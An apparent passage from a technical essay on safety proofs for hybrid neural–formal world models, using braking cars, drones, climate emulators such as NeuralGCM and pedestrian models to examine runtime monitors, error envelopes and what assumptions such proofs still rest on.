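Prebet and colleagues applied ModelPlex to a car that follows another in a single lane. The model lets the car in front accelerate or brake in any way within fixed limits. It assumes that the following car's brakes always deliver at least a minimum deceleration. A command passes the monitor if the following car could carry it out until the next control cycle, then brake at that minimum and still stop behind the car in front, even if that car brakes as hard as it can. If a command fails, the following car brakes instead.

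Prebet and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that this rule prevents collisions however long the trip lasts. They then trained a network to drive in a public simulator and tested it behind a car that made emergency stops. The network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs without a monitor and never crashed with one. The training simulator had rarely included emergency stops, so the network had not learned to leave enough room for them.

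Monitoring the environment worked less well. One safeguard was designed to restrict the network only while the simulation behaved like the model, but it differed from the model so often that a full check would have switched the safeguard off in most states. The check was therefore reduced to whether the current state was in the region covered by the proof.

One cause of disagreement was the simulator's coarse time step. For a second network, 221 simulated crashes happened even when the car made an emergency stop, although the proof rules this out. Such crashes disappeared when examined with a finer time step.

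The experiment is therefore good evidence that a monitor can stop a network from giving dangerous commands. It did not test what happens if the brakes are weaker than the model assumes. For the car that must stop within 40 m, the model assumes the brakes can decelerate it by at least 5.3 m/s². If they deliver only 3 m/s², full braking is still a permitted command, so a monitor that checks only commands raises no alarm.

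### Testing the disturbance bound in flight

In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) tested the error bound itself on a drone that was learning to follow a vertical path close to the floor. The formal core of the drone's model is a simple equation for vertical motion, and the disturbance that the equation leaves out depends on height and vertical speed.

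The software assumes that the disturbance always takes the worst value within the bound. For every state, it calculates the clearance from floor and ceiling that a safe controller can guarantee under this assumption. The learning controller may take any action while the guaranteed clearance is positive, and the safe controller takes over when it falls to zero.

The software can learn the bound by fitting a Gaussian process to measured disturbances and taking the 95% interval at each state. Updating the bound and the safe controller takes seconds or minutes. In the meantime, a monitor adds new measurements to the Gaussian process and recalculates the probability that the disturbance at the current state is inside the bound. If this probability falls below a threshold, the safe controller takes over, even if the calculated clearance is still positive.

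In one flight, the drone started with a cautious bound of ±1.5 m/s² and replaced it after ten seconds with one learned from its first measurements. The new bound was too narrow. The drone soon measured disturbances near the edge of this bound, and the monitor repeatedly intervened to keep the drone away from the floor. After 20 seconds of data, the software calculated a better bound, and the interventions stopped.

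Another test used a drone with a fixed bound of ±2 m/s², which was easily wide enough for normal flight. After about 45 seconds, the researchers switched on a fan on the floor, pointed slightly upwards. Without the monitor, the drone hit the floor repeatedly. With the monitor, the safe controller took over when the drone descended into the airflow, and the drone avoided the affected region for the rest of the flight.

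The safe controller was calculated from the same ±2 m/s² bound that the fan had just invalidated. Fisac and colleagues prove a theorem that explains how it can still work. States with the same guaranteed clearance form nested surfaces. If the bound holds everywhere on one surface between the drone and the danger, the safe controller will never let the drone cross that surface, even if the bound is wrong everywhere else.

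Checking this condition in flight was impractical because available numerical methods could estimate the required probability for only about 25 points at a time. The experiments therefore checked only the drone's current state. This weaker check guarantees only that, with at least the calculated probability, the safe controller will not reduce the clearance at that moment.

The fan's position probably helped. Its effect was strongest near the floor, so the drone met a weaker disturbance first, and climbing took it back into calmer air where the bound still held. If the disturbance had exceeded the bound at every height, the theorem's guarantee would not have applied anywhere.

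### Comparing a surrogate with itself

A monitor like Fisac and colleagues' has to wait for measurements. Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026), in *Hybrid Neural World Models*, instead look for signs of error in the surrogate's own predictions. They train one network to predict a system's state after any of several periods. To check a prediction for a period T, they also run the network in two steps of T/2. An exact model would give the same result both ways. Their error map shows the size of the difference at every point in space.

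The tests covered waves in a chemical reaction, gas flows with shock waves and a bouncing ball. On the same processor, the network running alone was 72 times as fast as a standard solver for the chemical waves and 26 times as fast for the gas flows. It was no faster for a single bouncing ball because the solver was already very fast.

The fallback sends the solver the quarter of cases with the highest average map values. This reduced the average error by between 43% and 52%, but the speed-up fell to about three times. It could hardly exceed four times if the solver still handles a quarter of the cases.

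The map is useful for ranking predictions. Lakshmanan and Chopra counted the worst quarter of predictions as bad and measured how often a bad prediction had a higher map value than a good one. Across 54 test settings, the median rate was 76%, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was only 44% in one setting, where the ball's gravity and bounciness were far outside the training range and the network's main mistake was miscounting collisions.

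Such a map can't serve as an error envelope. Lakshmanan and Chopra prove that if the network's error is at most ε, and the real system magnifies differences by at most a factor L over half the period, the map value is at most (2 + L)·ε. A small error therefore implies a small map value, but a safety proof needs the converse, which is false. For example, a network that always returns its input unchanged gives the same answer in one step or two, so its map is zero everywhere, however large its error. Lakshmanan and Chopra found that networks trained only to agree with themselves learned to do this.

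A more realistic network can have the same problem. Suppose it has learned that the car always brakes at 5.8 m/s². From 20 m/s, it predicts a speed of 8.4 m/s after two seconds, whether it makes one prediction or two in a row, so the map is zero. But if the car actually brakes at 3 m/s², it is still travelling at 14 m/s after two seconds.

A large map value proves that at least one of the two predictions has a large error. If they differ by 2 m/s, at least one must be wrong by 1 m/s or more. But the error may be in the two-step prediction, which the software uses only for the check.

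Small errors are also difficult to catch. Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, found this in a simulation of a collapsing star, where a network replaced a slow calculation of how neutrinos interact with matter. A gate sent a cell of the simulation back to the exact solver if its state was too far from the training data. The gate detected large errors very well but small ones much less well. It prevented crashes, but after 6,000 steps the density at the star's centre was 19.9% too low because small errors in the same direction had accumulated.

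With the gate, the simulation also ran about 5% slower than with the solver alone. The gate sent 96.8% to 99.7% of the cells to the solver, and each check took 39% as long as a solver call. Thümmler and Kuroda calculate that this gate would have saved time only if it had sent fewer than 53% of the cells.

A reachable-set proof allows for small errors that accumulate, but a gate that only recognises unusual states does not.

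### What a passed check leaves open

A single measurement clearly outside a guaranteed envelope proves the envelope wrong, but one inside it shows only that the envelope held at that moment and in that state. Engineers need a limit on how quickly the error can change before they can say anything about the next moment.

Fisac and colleagues calculate how long a passed check remains valid. If the error is a distance m inside the envelope, it stays inside for at least

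m / ((L_d + L_ε)·C).

L_d and L_ε are Lipschitz constants for the error and for the edge of the envelope, and C is the fastest rate at which the state can change. Suppose the car's braking error is inside an envelope of constant width, 0.3 m/s² from the edge. If the error depends only on speed and can change by at most 0.1 m/s² per m/s, and the car slows by at most 6.3 m/s each second, the check is valid for about half a second. Like the smoothness-based bounds, this calculation requires an assumed Lipschitz constant for the real brakes.

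Normal operation may not test the part of the envelope that matters most. If a driver brakes gently at 2 m/s² and the car slows at 2 m/s², the measurement gives little evidence about whether full braking would deliver 5.3 m/s². A car could drive for months without braking hard, so the bound might first be tested in an emergency.

The monitor also misses errors that its sensors don't reveal. Take the camera system that puts an obstacle 40 m away when it is really 37 m away. After one second of braking at 5.8 m/s², the model predicts a remaining distance of 22.9 m. If the camera's error is still 3 m, it also reports 22.9 m, so the monitor detects no discrepancy even though the real distance is 19.9 m. Only a separate sensor, such as radar, could reveal the error.

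### When detection comes too late

Suppose the car starts full braking from 20 m/s with an obstacle 40 m ahead, but oil on the road limits its deceleration to 3 m/s². After 0.1 s, its speed has fallen by 0.3 m/s instead of at least 0.53 m/s. This is far outside the envelope, even allowing for sensor noise, so the monitor raises the alarm immediately.

The alarm doesn't help, and a faster monitor wouldn't either, because the car is already braking as hard as it can. It needs 66.7 m to stop and reaches the obstacle at about 46 km/h.

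A monitor can prevent a crash only if, when it detects the failure, there is still a safe fallback that does not depend on the failed envelope. Suppose a brake fluid leak is the cause instead of oil, and the car has a separate electric brake. The table shows how much total braking the car needs if the main brakes deliver 3 m/s² until the electric brake takes effect.

| Electric brake takes effect after | Speed | Distance left | Total braking needed |
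|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 19.7 m/s | 38.0 m | 5.1 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 18.5 m/s | 30.4 m | 5.6 m/s² |
| 1 s | 17.0 m/s | 21.5 m | 6.7 m/s² |
| 2 s | 14.0 m/s | 6.0 m | 16.3 m/s² |

After one second, a strong electric brake could still prevent the crash. After two seconds, the required braking exceeds what ordinary tyres can provide. On the oily road, the electric brake wouldn't help at any time, because it acts through the same tyres.

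The surrogates in the simulations have a more dependable fallback, because the solver does not rely on the network and the simulation can pause until the solver finishes. In a moving car, a detailed simulation of the brake discs that takes an hour would be too slow to serve as a fallback.

Engineers can include the fallback in the safety proof by giving it a wider envelope than normal operation. This works if the fallback is a different action, such as steering into an empty lane that the car keeps available. If the fallback is full braking, the proof has to use the wider envelope for the stop. With the core's envelope of ±2 m/s², the car again needs up to 50 m to stop, so the network's narrower envelope provides no benefit.

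The car could also test its brakes before it needs them. On a clear road, 0.1 s of full braking slows the car by at most about 0.6 m/s and would reveal whether it can decelerate at only 3 m/s². If so, the car could slow to 15.4 m/s, from which it can stop within 40 m even at that rate. But the test covers only the stretch of road where the car performs it, and the oil may begin 100 m further on.

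## What hybrid models can represent that purely formal models cannot

A hand-written model can fail to describe something for three reasons. People may be unable to write down the function, such as how disc temperature, tyre wear and road surface together determine a car's braking. The model may have no variable for the cause, such as a trailer. Or the model may grow too large for a person to audit or a prover to handle. A learned component helps a great deal when the function is hard to write down, but very little when a variable is missing. It also helps with size, mainly by reducing how much a person has to read.

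### Functions that nobody can write by hand

A formal language can express any neural network, because a network is a long formula. In practice, purely formal models are limited to formulas that people can work out themselves. Nobody would find several thousand suitable constants for a model of brakes by reasoning about brakes, but training software routinely finds them.

The strongest example is NeuralGCM, a weather and climate model presented in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023). A general circulation model calculates how air moves around the globe by solving the equations of fluid motion and heat on a grid. Clouds are smaller than the grid's cells, so modellers add hand-tuned formulas for their average effect. NeuralGCM replaces these formulas with a neural network. Its formal core tracks wind, temperature, surface pressure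 and three forms of water. The network takes as input one vertical column of air at a time, together with sunlight, sea ice and sea surface temperature, and returns a correction to the rates of change in that column.

In earlier hybrid models of the atmosphere, the network was usually trained separately from the core, and many of these models became unstable once the two were connected. Kochkov and colleagues instead ran the whole model for up to five days of simulated weather, compared the result with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations, and adjusted the network to reduce the difference. The network could therefore learn how the core reacts to its corrections.

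For forecasts of one to three days, NeuralGCM was about as accurate as the best purely learned model. A version that produces many slightly different forecasts had lower errors than the European weather centre's ensemble for almost all variables and forecast lengths. In a simulation of 2020 with observed sea temperatures, NeuralGCM's error in global mean temperature was 0.16 K, compared with 0.45 K when using the average of past years. The simulation also produced 83 tropical cyclones, close to the 86 in the ERA5 reanalysis, while a much more detailed physics-based model produced 40.

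In 24 hours, NeuralGCM simulated 70,000 days of weather on a single chip, while the detailed model simulated 19 days on 13,824 processor cores. Much of this gain comes from NeuralGCM's coarser grid, but a coarse grid is useful only if the model also accounts for what happens inside its cells.

At first, only 22 of 37 simulations completed 40 years without becoming unstable. *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability in an AI emulator* (2025) later kept all 37 stable from 1980 to 2023 by holding the global mean surface pressure fixed. This pressure reflects the total weight of the air, so fixing it is a simple physical constraint that an auditor can understand.

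The original network returns only the net change of water in a column, so it cannot separate rain from evaporation. *Neural general circulation models for modeling precipitation* (Hoyer, Kochkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor trained directly on precipitation observations. The successor remains stable for decades and simulates precipitation better than existing models. An earlier preprint, *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (Yuval, Langmore and colleagues, 2024), reported more realistic extremes and a more accurate daily cycle of rain. Climate models have long simulated both poorly, so this is good evidence that a learned term can describe what hand-written formulas have not.

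### Causes that have no variable

A network can only compute functions of its inputs. Suppose the braking car weighs 1,500 kg and its brakes produce 8,700 N, which slows it at 5.8 m/s². If it pulls a 570 kg trailer without brakes, the same force slows it at only 4.2 m/s². A network with no input that reveals the trailer must predict the same deceleration in both cases. The true values differ by 1.6 m/s², so at least one prediction is wrong by 0.8 m/s² or more, regardless of the network's size or the amount of data.

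Its best prediction is 5.0 ± 0.8 m/s². The worst-case stopping distance is then 47.6 m, and the proof fails even for cars without a trailer. A better formal core solves this without learning. Newton's second law has a variable for mass, so engineers who add the trailer's mass get the right deceleration both with and without the trailer.

In this example, engineers can measure the error from the missing cause if some of their test stops include a trailer. A missing cause is harder to notice when it has always changed together with one of the model's variables. NeuralGCM has this problem. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator* (2025) points out that it has no inputs for greenhouse gases or aerosols and no separate land component.

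Over recent decades, the sea surface warmed while the lower stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather, cooled. Rising carbon dioxide and ozone loss caused most of that cooling, but NeuralGCM could still reproduce it by associating warm seas with a cold stratosphere. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) tested NeuralGCM with the sea surface warmed everywhere by the same amount and nothing else changed. The model again produced strong cooling high above the tropics, which Chen and colleagues consider likely nonphysical. The historical data could not have exposed this mistake, because the two trends always occurred together.

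NeuralGCM did better closer to the ground, at least for moderate warming. When the sea was 2 K warmer, the air near the surface warmed by about 1.9 K. When the sea was 4 K warmer, it warmed by 3.0 K, compared with an average of 4.2 K in seven physics-based models. Chen and colleagues expected some shortfall because NeuralGCM lacks the feedbacks from land. The belt of strong westerly winds in the southern hemisphere also moved towards the equator, while in the physics-based models it moved towards the pole. Kochkov and colleagues had already found that their simulations drifted in warmer climates.

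The physical core probably helps in such tests. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI climate models, including two versions of NeuralGCM, under common rules. When the sea was made 2 K warmer, two of the purely learned models simulated cooling over much of the world's land. But *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) notes that two other purely learned models captured most of the historical warming trend, as NeuralGCM did, so a model can capture that trend without a physical core.

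Henn and colleagues prohibited the obvious remedy, adding carbon dioxide as an input, because carbon dioxide has risen so steadily that a network can infer the date from it and memorise when individual events, such as major El Niños, took place. The purely learned model in *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) does have this input. When the researchers held it at its 1940 value but let the seas warm as observed, the model's warming trend fell to about half of the real one. That drop is too large, because warmer seas should warm the land anyway. The network had used carbon dioxide as a proxy for the whole warming trend.

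A model can learn to separate two causes only if they vary independently in its training data. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) achieved accurate results by training on simulations in which carbon dioxide changed at random. The historical record contains no such data, so the simulations had to come from a physics-based model. Brake engineers can collect independently varied data in physical tests by loading a car, heating its discs and wetting the road in any combination.

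### Letting software choose the variables

Engineers can also let software find the variables. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes agents that learn a compact description of their surroundings while they act, and a verifier that checks the specification against this description. The description consists of latent states, which are codes that a network produces without anyone assigning them a physical meaning. For a warehouse robot, one latent state might cover every camera image in which the aisle ahead is clear, and another might capture a pattern that no engineer would have thought to define.

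For a proof about latent states to carry over, engineers need to know how far the learned description departs from the real environment. Researchers use bisimulation for this, treating two situations as equivalent if they bring the same reward and lead, with the same probabilities, to equivalent situations. Bisimulation metrics measure how far two situations are from being equivalent, and related calculations bound the errors in a learned model's rewards and transition probabilities. These calculations require only a way to simulate the environment, not its equations.

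Delgrange warns that current estimates of this error are conservative and often assume that the data distribution never changes, or that the agent has already explored everything. His example is a delivery robot that trains mainly in a warehouse's main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it, and the robot rarely went there during training. Delgrange's paper is a research agenda, and its goal is a verifier that would mark such a route as uncertified and update its error bounds as the robot collects data.

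Learned states relax the limit on variables, because nobody has to list them in advance. But an error bound on a latent state doesn't by itself show whether that state involves physical harm. Suppose the robot moves from latent state 17 to latent state 42 with a probability of 0.99, and engineers have proved that this figure is accurate to within 0.005. They still don't know whether anyone gets hurt in state 42. They also need to show that every situation in which the robot hits a person maps to a latent state labeled "unsafe". That is a claim about how sensor data maps to model states, and nobody can write down a correct map to check it against.

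The reward also determines which differences the learned description keeps. Suppose the reward ignores workers, and workers always step aside so that the robot's progress is the same with or without them. The model can then merge a clear aisle and an occupied one into a single state with zero abstraction error, even though a person could be injured in the occupied one. People therefore still have to specify the harm before the software chooses the variables.

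In Delgrange's other proposal, when the robot meets something new, a language model writes a small program in a formal modelling language and a verifier checks it. People can read the program and its variables, which makes this a promising way to add variables to the formal core itself. But because the verifier compares the program with the specification, a program that leaves out the forklifts may pass, and only observations of the warehouse can reveal the omission.

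### What people can audit and provers can handle

Some purely formal models are already too long to read. Kochkov and colleagues count 376,578 lines of code in a standard American atmosphere model and 5,417 in GraphCast, a purely learned one. GraphCast isn't easier to audit, though, because its behaviour depends on millions of learned weights stored outside the code.

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, illustrates the difficulty by describing a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. If the program passes 120 tests, we know only that those 120 entries are correct. The same tests justify more trust in an ordinary calculator because it follows a short procedure that people can prove correct. Worden argues that a large network is like the table, since the only complete theory of it is a list of its weights. He concludes that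 a world model must consist of symbolic AI or conventional software.

A hybrid model can avoid this problem because its proof needs only the error envelope, not a theory of the network. A program could check every entry in the multiplication table against the definition of multiplication without anyone knowing where the entries came from. Engineers do much the same when they prove a bound on a surrogate. The box-by-box certificates prove general properties of moderate-sized networks for whole sets of inputs, so Worden is too sweeping when he writes that this cannot be done. His argument is much stronger for a network that corrects the real brakes, because braking has no definition to check the network against.

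The auditor of a hybrid model therefore has less to read but has to judge the evidence for the envelope. Learned components make the proof easier only sometimes. A surrogate can replace a formula that proof software handles badly, but a learned residual adds a network to the equations the software already had to analyse. NeuralGCM is far too large for such software. Even its coarsest grid has about 8,000 columns of air with 32 levels each, or more than a million numbers in total, while the largest reachable-set calculation described earlier had 72 variables.

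Software can sometimes express the learned part as a readable equation. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes a version of the climate model ICON-A in which software searched the data for an equation to represent a process that the grid cannot resolve. The equation improved agreement with observations after the researchers retuned the other formulas to match. Such an equation can join the formal core, where an auditor can examine it like any other.

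### Measuring expressiveness by the width of the envelope

A wide enough envelope can contain any phenomenon, but the guarantee may then be vacuous, as it was with the ±6 m/s² envelope around the braking core. The guarantee's usefulness depends on how narrow an envelope the engineers can justify, at what confidence and over which operating domain.

For example, suppose held-out stops on dry roads give the following envelopes for one braking network that predicts 5.8 m/s².

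| Confidence for one stop | Half-width | Worst-case stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.3 m/s² | 36.4 m |
| 99% | 0.6 m/s² | 38.5 m |
| 99.9% | 1.1 m/s² | 42.6 m |

Every row uses the same network, which describes braking well enough to prove the 40 m limit at 99% confidence but not at 99.9%. On wet roads the widths might be twice as large, or unknown. A claim that a hybrid model "can represent" braking is therefore incomplete without all three figures.

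By this measure, NeuralGCM's contribution is hard to judge. Kochkov and colleagues report average errors rather than error bounds. They tested their forecasts on 732 starting times in 2020, two for each day. One could calculate a statistical bound from these, but consecutive forecasts cover mostly the same weather, so they provide much less information than 732 independent cases would. There are no held-out cases for a climate 4 K warmer. Henn and colleagues point out that simulations of such a climate have no definitive ground truth, only estimates from physics-based models.

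Climate researchers usually express uncertainty through the spread of an ensemble, a set of simulations that differ in their starting conditions or in the model used. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) compares five AI models, including NeuralGCM, with five physics-based ones. For monthly temperatures over land, the AI models typically differed from one another by about 0.9 K and the physics-based models by about 1.5 K. Compared with ERA5, the AI ensemble's spread was too narrow and the physics-based ensemble's was too wide. The physics-based ensemble was more poorly calibrated, but a spread that is too narrow is more dangerous in a safety argument.

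Landsberg and colleagues suggest that the AI models agree so closely because they all learned the seasons from ERA5. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right. When the sea was 2 K warmer, their typical disagreement grew to about 1.2 K, so the spread is some indication that conditions differ from the training data, but it doesn't bound the error that all the models could share.

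The width of the envelope also depends on the question, so a hybrid model may be informative about one quantity and vacuous about another. Small errors in today's weather grow so quickly that a valid envelope for the temperature in one city a month ahead would cover nearly the whole range possible for the season. An envelope for the average temperature of a year could be much narrower.

### People

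Purely formal models tend to have their widest envelopes where people are involved. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that a readable and highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They instead propose a nondeterministic model that lists possible behaviours for each person.

Suppose a pedestrian stands beside the road and may step out at any time. The car may not be moving when someone is in its path. At speed v and with guaranteed braking b, it can stop in time as long as it is at least v²/(2b) away. Once it is closer, it has to drive past before the pedestrian can reach its path. If the car holds its speed and has length ℓ, this takes

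v/(2b) + ℓ/v.

The pedestrian must therefore stand far enough to the side to need at least this long. The table shows the required distance for a 4.5 m car with b = 5.3 m/s².

| Car's speed | Time to get past | Distance needed if pedestrians move at up to 3 m/s | Distance needed at up to 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 2.1 s | 6.3 m | 3.2 m |
| 10 m/s | 1.4 s | 4.2 m | 2.1 m |
| 7 m/s | 1.3 s | 3.9 m | 2.0 m |
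| 3 m/s | 1.8 s | 5.3 m | 2.7 m |

The 3 m/s model is informative on a road with wide verges. The car may pass at 20 m/s if pedestrians are 7 m away, but it has to slow to about 10 m/s if they are 4.5 m away. Anyone can check this rule, and it doesn't require predicting what the pedestrian wants.

On an ordinary street, where people stand 2 m from the car's path, the same model forbids passing them at any speed. Slowing below about 7 m/s doesn't help, because the car then takes longer to get its full length past the pedestrian. The car would have to stop and wait until the pedestrian left.

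A learned component could narrow the set of pedestrian behaviours the model has to consider. A network might infer from posture and walking direction that a pedestrian won't exceed 1.5 m/s over the next 1.3 seconds. A car travelling at 7 m/s could then just pass at a distance of 2 m. But no equation describes how pedestrians move, so the bound can only be statistical. If the prediction fails once in 1,000 cases and the car passes 1,000 people a day, someone moves faster than the bound about once a day. Most of these people won't be heading into the road, but the proof no longer covers them.

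Dalrymple and colleagues also allow the listed behaviours to be random, so engineers could assume that a pedestrian steps out with a probability of at most one in 100,000 in any second, whatever has happened before. If a car passes 2 m away at 10 m/s, only a step within a particular 0.7-second window leads to a collision, even if the pedestrian moves at 3 m/s. The probability of a collision is then at most about seven in a million per pass.

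Engineers could support the assumed rate with 95% confidence by watching independent pedestrians for a total of 83 hours without seeing anyone step out. They would have to repeat the observations once people got used to the cars, because pedestrians who know a car will always try to stop may step out more often.

Worden argues that a world model for today's AI systems has to include the social world, not just pedestrians and other physical things, because the systems' unforeseen consequences also affect people's relationships, beliefs and institutions. He lists three ways in which social theories fall short of physical ones: nobody can say precisely where they apply, they don't explain large amounts of data from a few assumptions, and they are mostly not offered as predictions of what people will do. He suggests using broad probability distributions and accepting that the model will then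 block some actions, much as the 3 m/s model stops the car on an ordinary street.

Unclear boundaries are a particular problem for a hybrid model, because an error envelope applies only within a stated operating domain. Engineers can limit a braking model to dry roads and discs below 500 °C, but it is much less clear how to state the conditions under which a model of public trust in a bank is valid.

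There can also be no reference to measure a network's error against. Worden wants the world model to predict what users will think of a chatbot's answers, so that it can detect a dangerous state of mind. He concedes that such predictions will be unreliable, since people are often wrong about what others think of them. A network might still predict better than any hand-written theory, but to bound its error, engineers would need to measure users' states of mind. If they used a questionnaire, the error bound would apply only to the users' answers, and a user in danger may not answer truthfully.

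## What must still be trusted, and whether it can be checked

For hybrid models, the critics' argument that a formal model only moves trust from one place to another has three premises:

1. The safety proof is conditional on the error envelope.
2. An envelope for the real system rests on an assumption that data cannot establish.
3. A proof is no more trustworthy than the assumptions it depends on.

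If all three are true, the proof that the car stops within 40 m is no more trustworthy than, say, an engineer's judgement of how quickly braking can change with speed.

### How much of the envelope the car needs

The proof assumes that braking stays within the envelope, between 5.3 and 6.3 m/s², throughout the stop, but the car can stop safely under a weaker condition. To stop within 40 m from 20 m/s, it only needs braking that averages at least 5 m/s² over those 40 m. If the brakes deliver 4 m/s² for the first 10 m and 5.5 m/s² after that, the car stops after 39.1 m, even though braking is far below the envelope for about a quarter of the distance.

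An auditor who doubts the envelope can therefore look for the weakest assumption that still gives the result. Engineers can test the average just by measuring stopping distances, but the average covers only full stops from 20 m/s. The envelope also supports proofs about other speeds and manoeuvres.

A guarantee also depends on assumptions other than the envelope. Dickson describes how engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to prove that bugs would not make the Perseverance Mars lander's software fail. The proof didn't cover the landing itself, or even a faulty transistor in the lander's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to computers and software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

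The braking proof likewise assumes that the sensors measure distance correctly, that the computer runs the controller correctly, and that the car's brakes match those in the equations. Dickson considers this last kind of assumption especially hard to check and expects such guarantees to need continuous physical inspections, because owners cannot easily tell whether their machine matches the one in the proof. For example, if a garage fits cheaper brake pads, the proof may no longer apply to the car, even if the software is unchanged.

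### What data can establish

A proved bound needs no measurements, but it limits only the gap between a network and a known equation or program. In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) argue that engineers can check with high confidence whether a computer solves its equations correctly. They see validation, which is checking whether the equations describe the physical events, as the main bottleneck.

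Random sampling is a partial exception to the second premise. Suppose engineers draw 299 brake discs at random from a warehouse of 10,000 and put each through the same bench test. If none fails, they can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the discs in the warehouse would fail that test. The random draw justifies this conclusion, so they don't have to assume that the discs resemble one another.

However, the conclusion covers only this batch and this test. A safety proof must also cover discs after three winters on salted roads, and nobody can draw a random sample of future stops. The second premise is therefore correct for the claims that safety proofs need.

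### What follows from an uncertain assumption

If the proof is correct, the car stops in time whenever the proof's assumptions are true, so the probability that it stops in time is at least the probability that they are true. It may be higher, because the car may also stop in time when an assumption is false. For example, if engineers are 98% sure that the assumptions will hold in the next emergency stop, and the car would still stop in time in half of the remaining cases, they should be 99% sure that it will stop in time.

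So the third premise is true of the guarantee but not of the car. Moving trust may also still achieve something. Before the proof, people had to trust that the car would stop in time, which they could test directly only by making it perform emergency stops in every situation it might meet. After the proof, they have to trust that braking stays within 0.5 m/s² of the prediction, and any hard stop on an empty test track could show this to be false. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the new assumption compares with the alternatives.

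### Hand-written models rest on assumptions too

Hand-written models have the same basic weakness. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued this in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, when authorities were using models to judge the safety of proposed nuclear waste sites. They wrote that we can prove a statement true only in a closed system, where nothing outside the statement can interfere. For example, someone who honestly promises to stay at home if it rains may still have to go out because of a death in the family, which makes the promise incomplete rather than false. Models of natural systems are always incomplete because they leave out small-scale processes and need inputs that nobody has measured everywhere.

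Agreement with measurements doesn't prove that a model is correct, since more than one model can fit the same data and two mistakes can cancel each other. Suppose a car's brakes slow it by 0.2 m/s² less than the equations assume, but the test track has an unnoticed upward slope of 2%, which adds about 0.2 m/s² of deceleration. The measured braking matches the prediction, but on a level road the car brakes less than predicted. Oreskes and colleagues argue that observations can confirm a model to some degree, especially if they are numerous and varied, but can never verify it.

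Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared the predictions of earlier groundwater models with what happened later. None of the models had predicted the future accurately. In several cases, the modellers had fitted them to short records that didn't include the full range of natural conditions. In other work they cite, models that matched past data well often predicted the future very poorly, either because the modellers had misunderstood the system or because the system changed.

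Other hand-written models have a much better record. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of civil engineering later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Bridge calculations also rest on assumptions about the world, but bridge engineers choose their materials and can test samples and add a safety margin, while a hydrologist has to take the rock as it is. This probably explains much of the difference, and in this respect a car's brakes are more like a bridge than an aquifer.

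Dalrymple and colleagues defend formal world models by arguing that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a requirement, then presumably nobody can ensure that it meets the requirement at all. This answers critics who single out formal models for resting on assumptions. But the same defence applies to every kind of model, including an opaque simulator, so we need to compare the models' assumptions to decide which deserves more trust.

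### Comparing the assumptions

The table compares three models of the braking car. The purely learned model is a network that predicts the car's motion without hand-written equations.

| | Formal core with a wide envelope | Hybrid model | Purely learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people assume | Braking stays between 4 and 8 m/s² | Braking stays within 0.5 m/s² of the corrected prediction | The network's predictions stay close enough to the real motion, ideally within a stated limit |
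| Who can check it | Brake engineers can check the equations and compare the range with data on pads and tyres | Brake engineers can check the core, and statisticians can check the evidence for the envelope | Statisticians can check the test results, but nobody can check the model's reasoning |
| How a false assumption shows | A stop with braking below 4 m/s² | A stop with an error above 0.5 m/s², which engineers can trace partly by checking the core's inputs | A wrong prediction, often with no indication of the cause |
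| Result for the 40 m limit | The proof fails, at 50 m | The proof succeeds, at 37.7 m | Depends on whether engineers can justify a narrow enough limit |

The hybrid model requires more trust than the formal core alone. People who accept the equations and the range of ±2 m/s² still have to decide whether to believe the network's ±0.5. That narrower range lets the proof succeed. The relocation argument is right that the proof then depends on an additional claim, but the claim is specific and explicit.

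Compared with a purely learned model, the hybrid model's core helps mainly with justifying the error envelope. If engineers could justify an envelope of ±0.5 m/s² around a purely learned prediction of braking, the proof would be just as strong. But as *Towards Safe World Models* points out, a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about when it is valid, whereas a learned simulator depends on its data and how well it generalises. If a test stop falls outside the envelope, the hybrid model's engineers can weigh the car and measure the slope of the road. Once they find an unrecorded trailer, they know which term to change and can predict how other trailers will affect braking.

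A narrow envelope is also easier to refute. A measurement of 4.5 m/s² on hot brakes contradicts the hybrid model's envelope but not the core's wider range. This helps only if engineers find the violation before a driver does. A narrow envelope is more likely to be false, so it needs more testing.

Statistical bounds take longer to refute because they permit some failures. If a bound should hold in 99% of stops, we would expect one failure in 100 test stops. Five or more failures in 100 independent stops would be good evidence against the bound, because the probability of that many is less than 0.4% if the true failure rate is 1%. But a true failure rate of 2% would usually produce only a few failures in 100 stops and could easily go unnoticed.

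### Optimising against the model

An envelope may hold almost everywhere and still fail where the controller uses it. Controllers choose actions that look good in the model, and an action can look good because the model mispredicts its effect.

Suppose the car must stop within 40 m, and the network predicts braking of 7 ± 0.5 m/s² on a road surface where the brakes deliver only 5.5. A driver who always travels at 20 m/s needs 36.4 m to stop, so the error does no harm. A controller that drives as fast as the proof allows would travel at 22.8 m/s, because the proof assumes braking of at least 6.5 m/s². At that speed, the car needs 47.3 m to stop.

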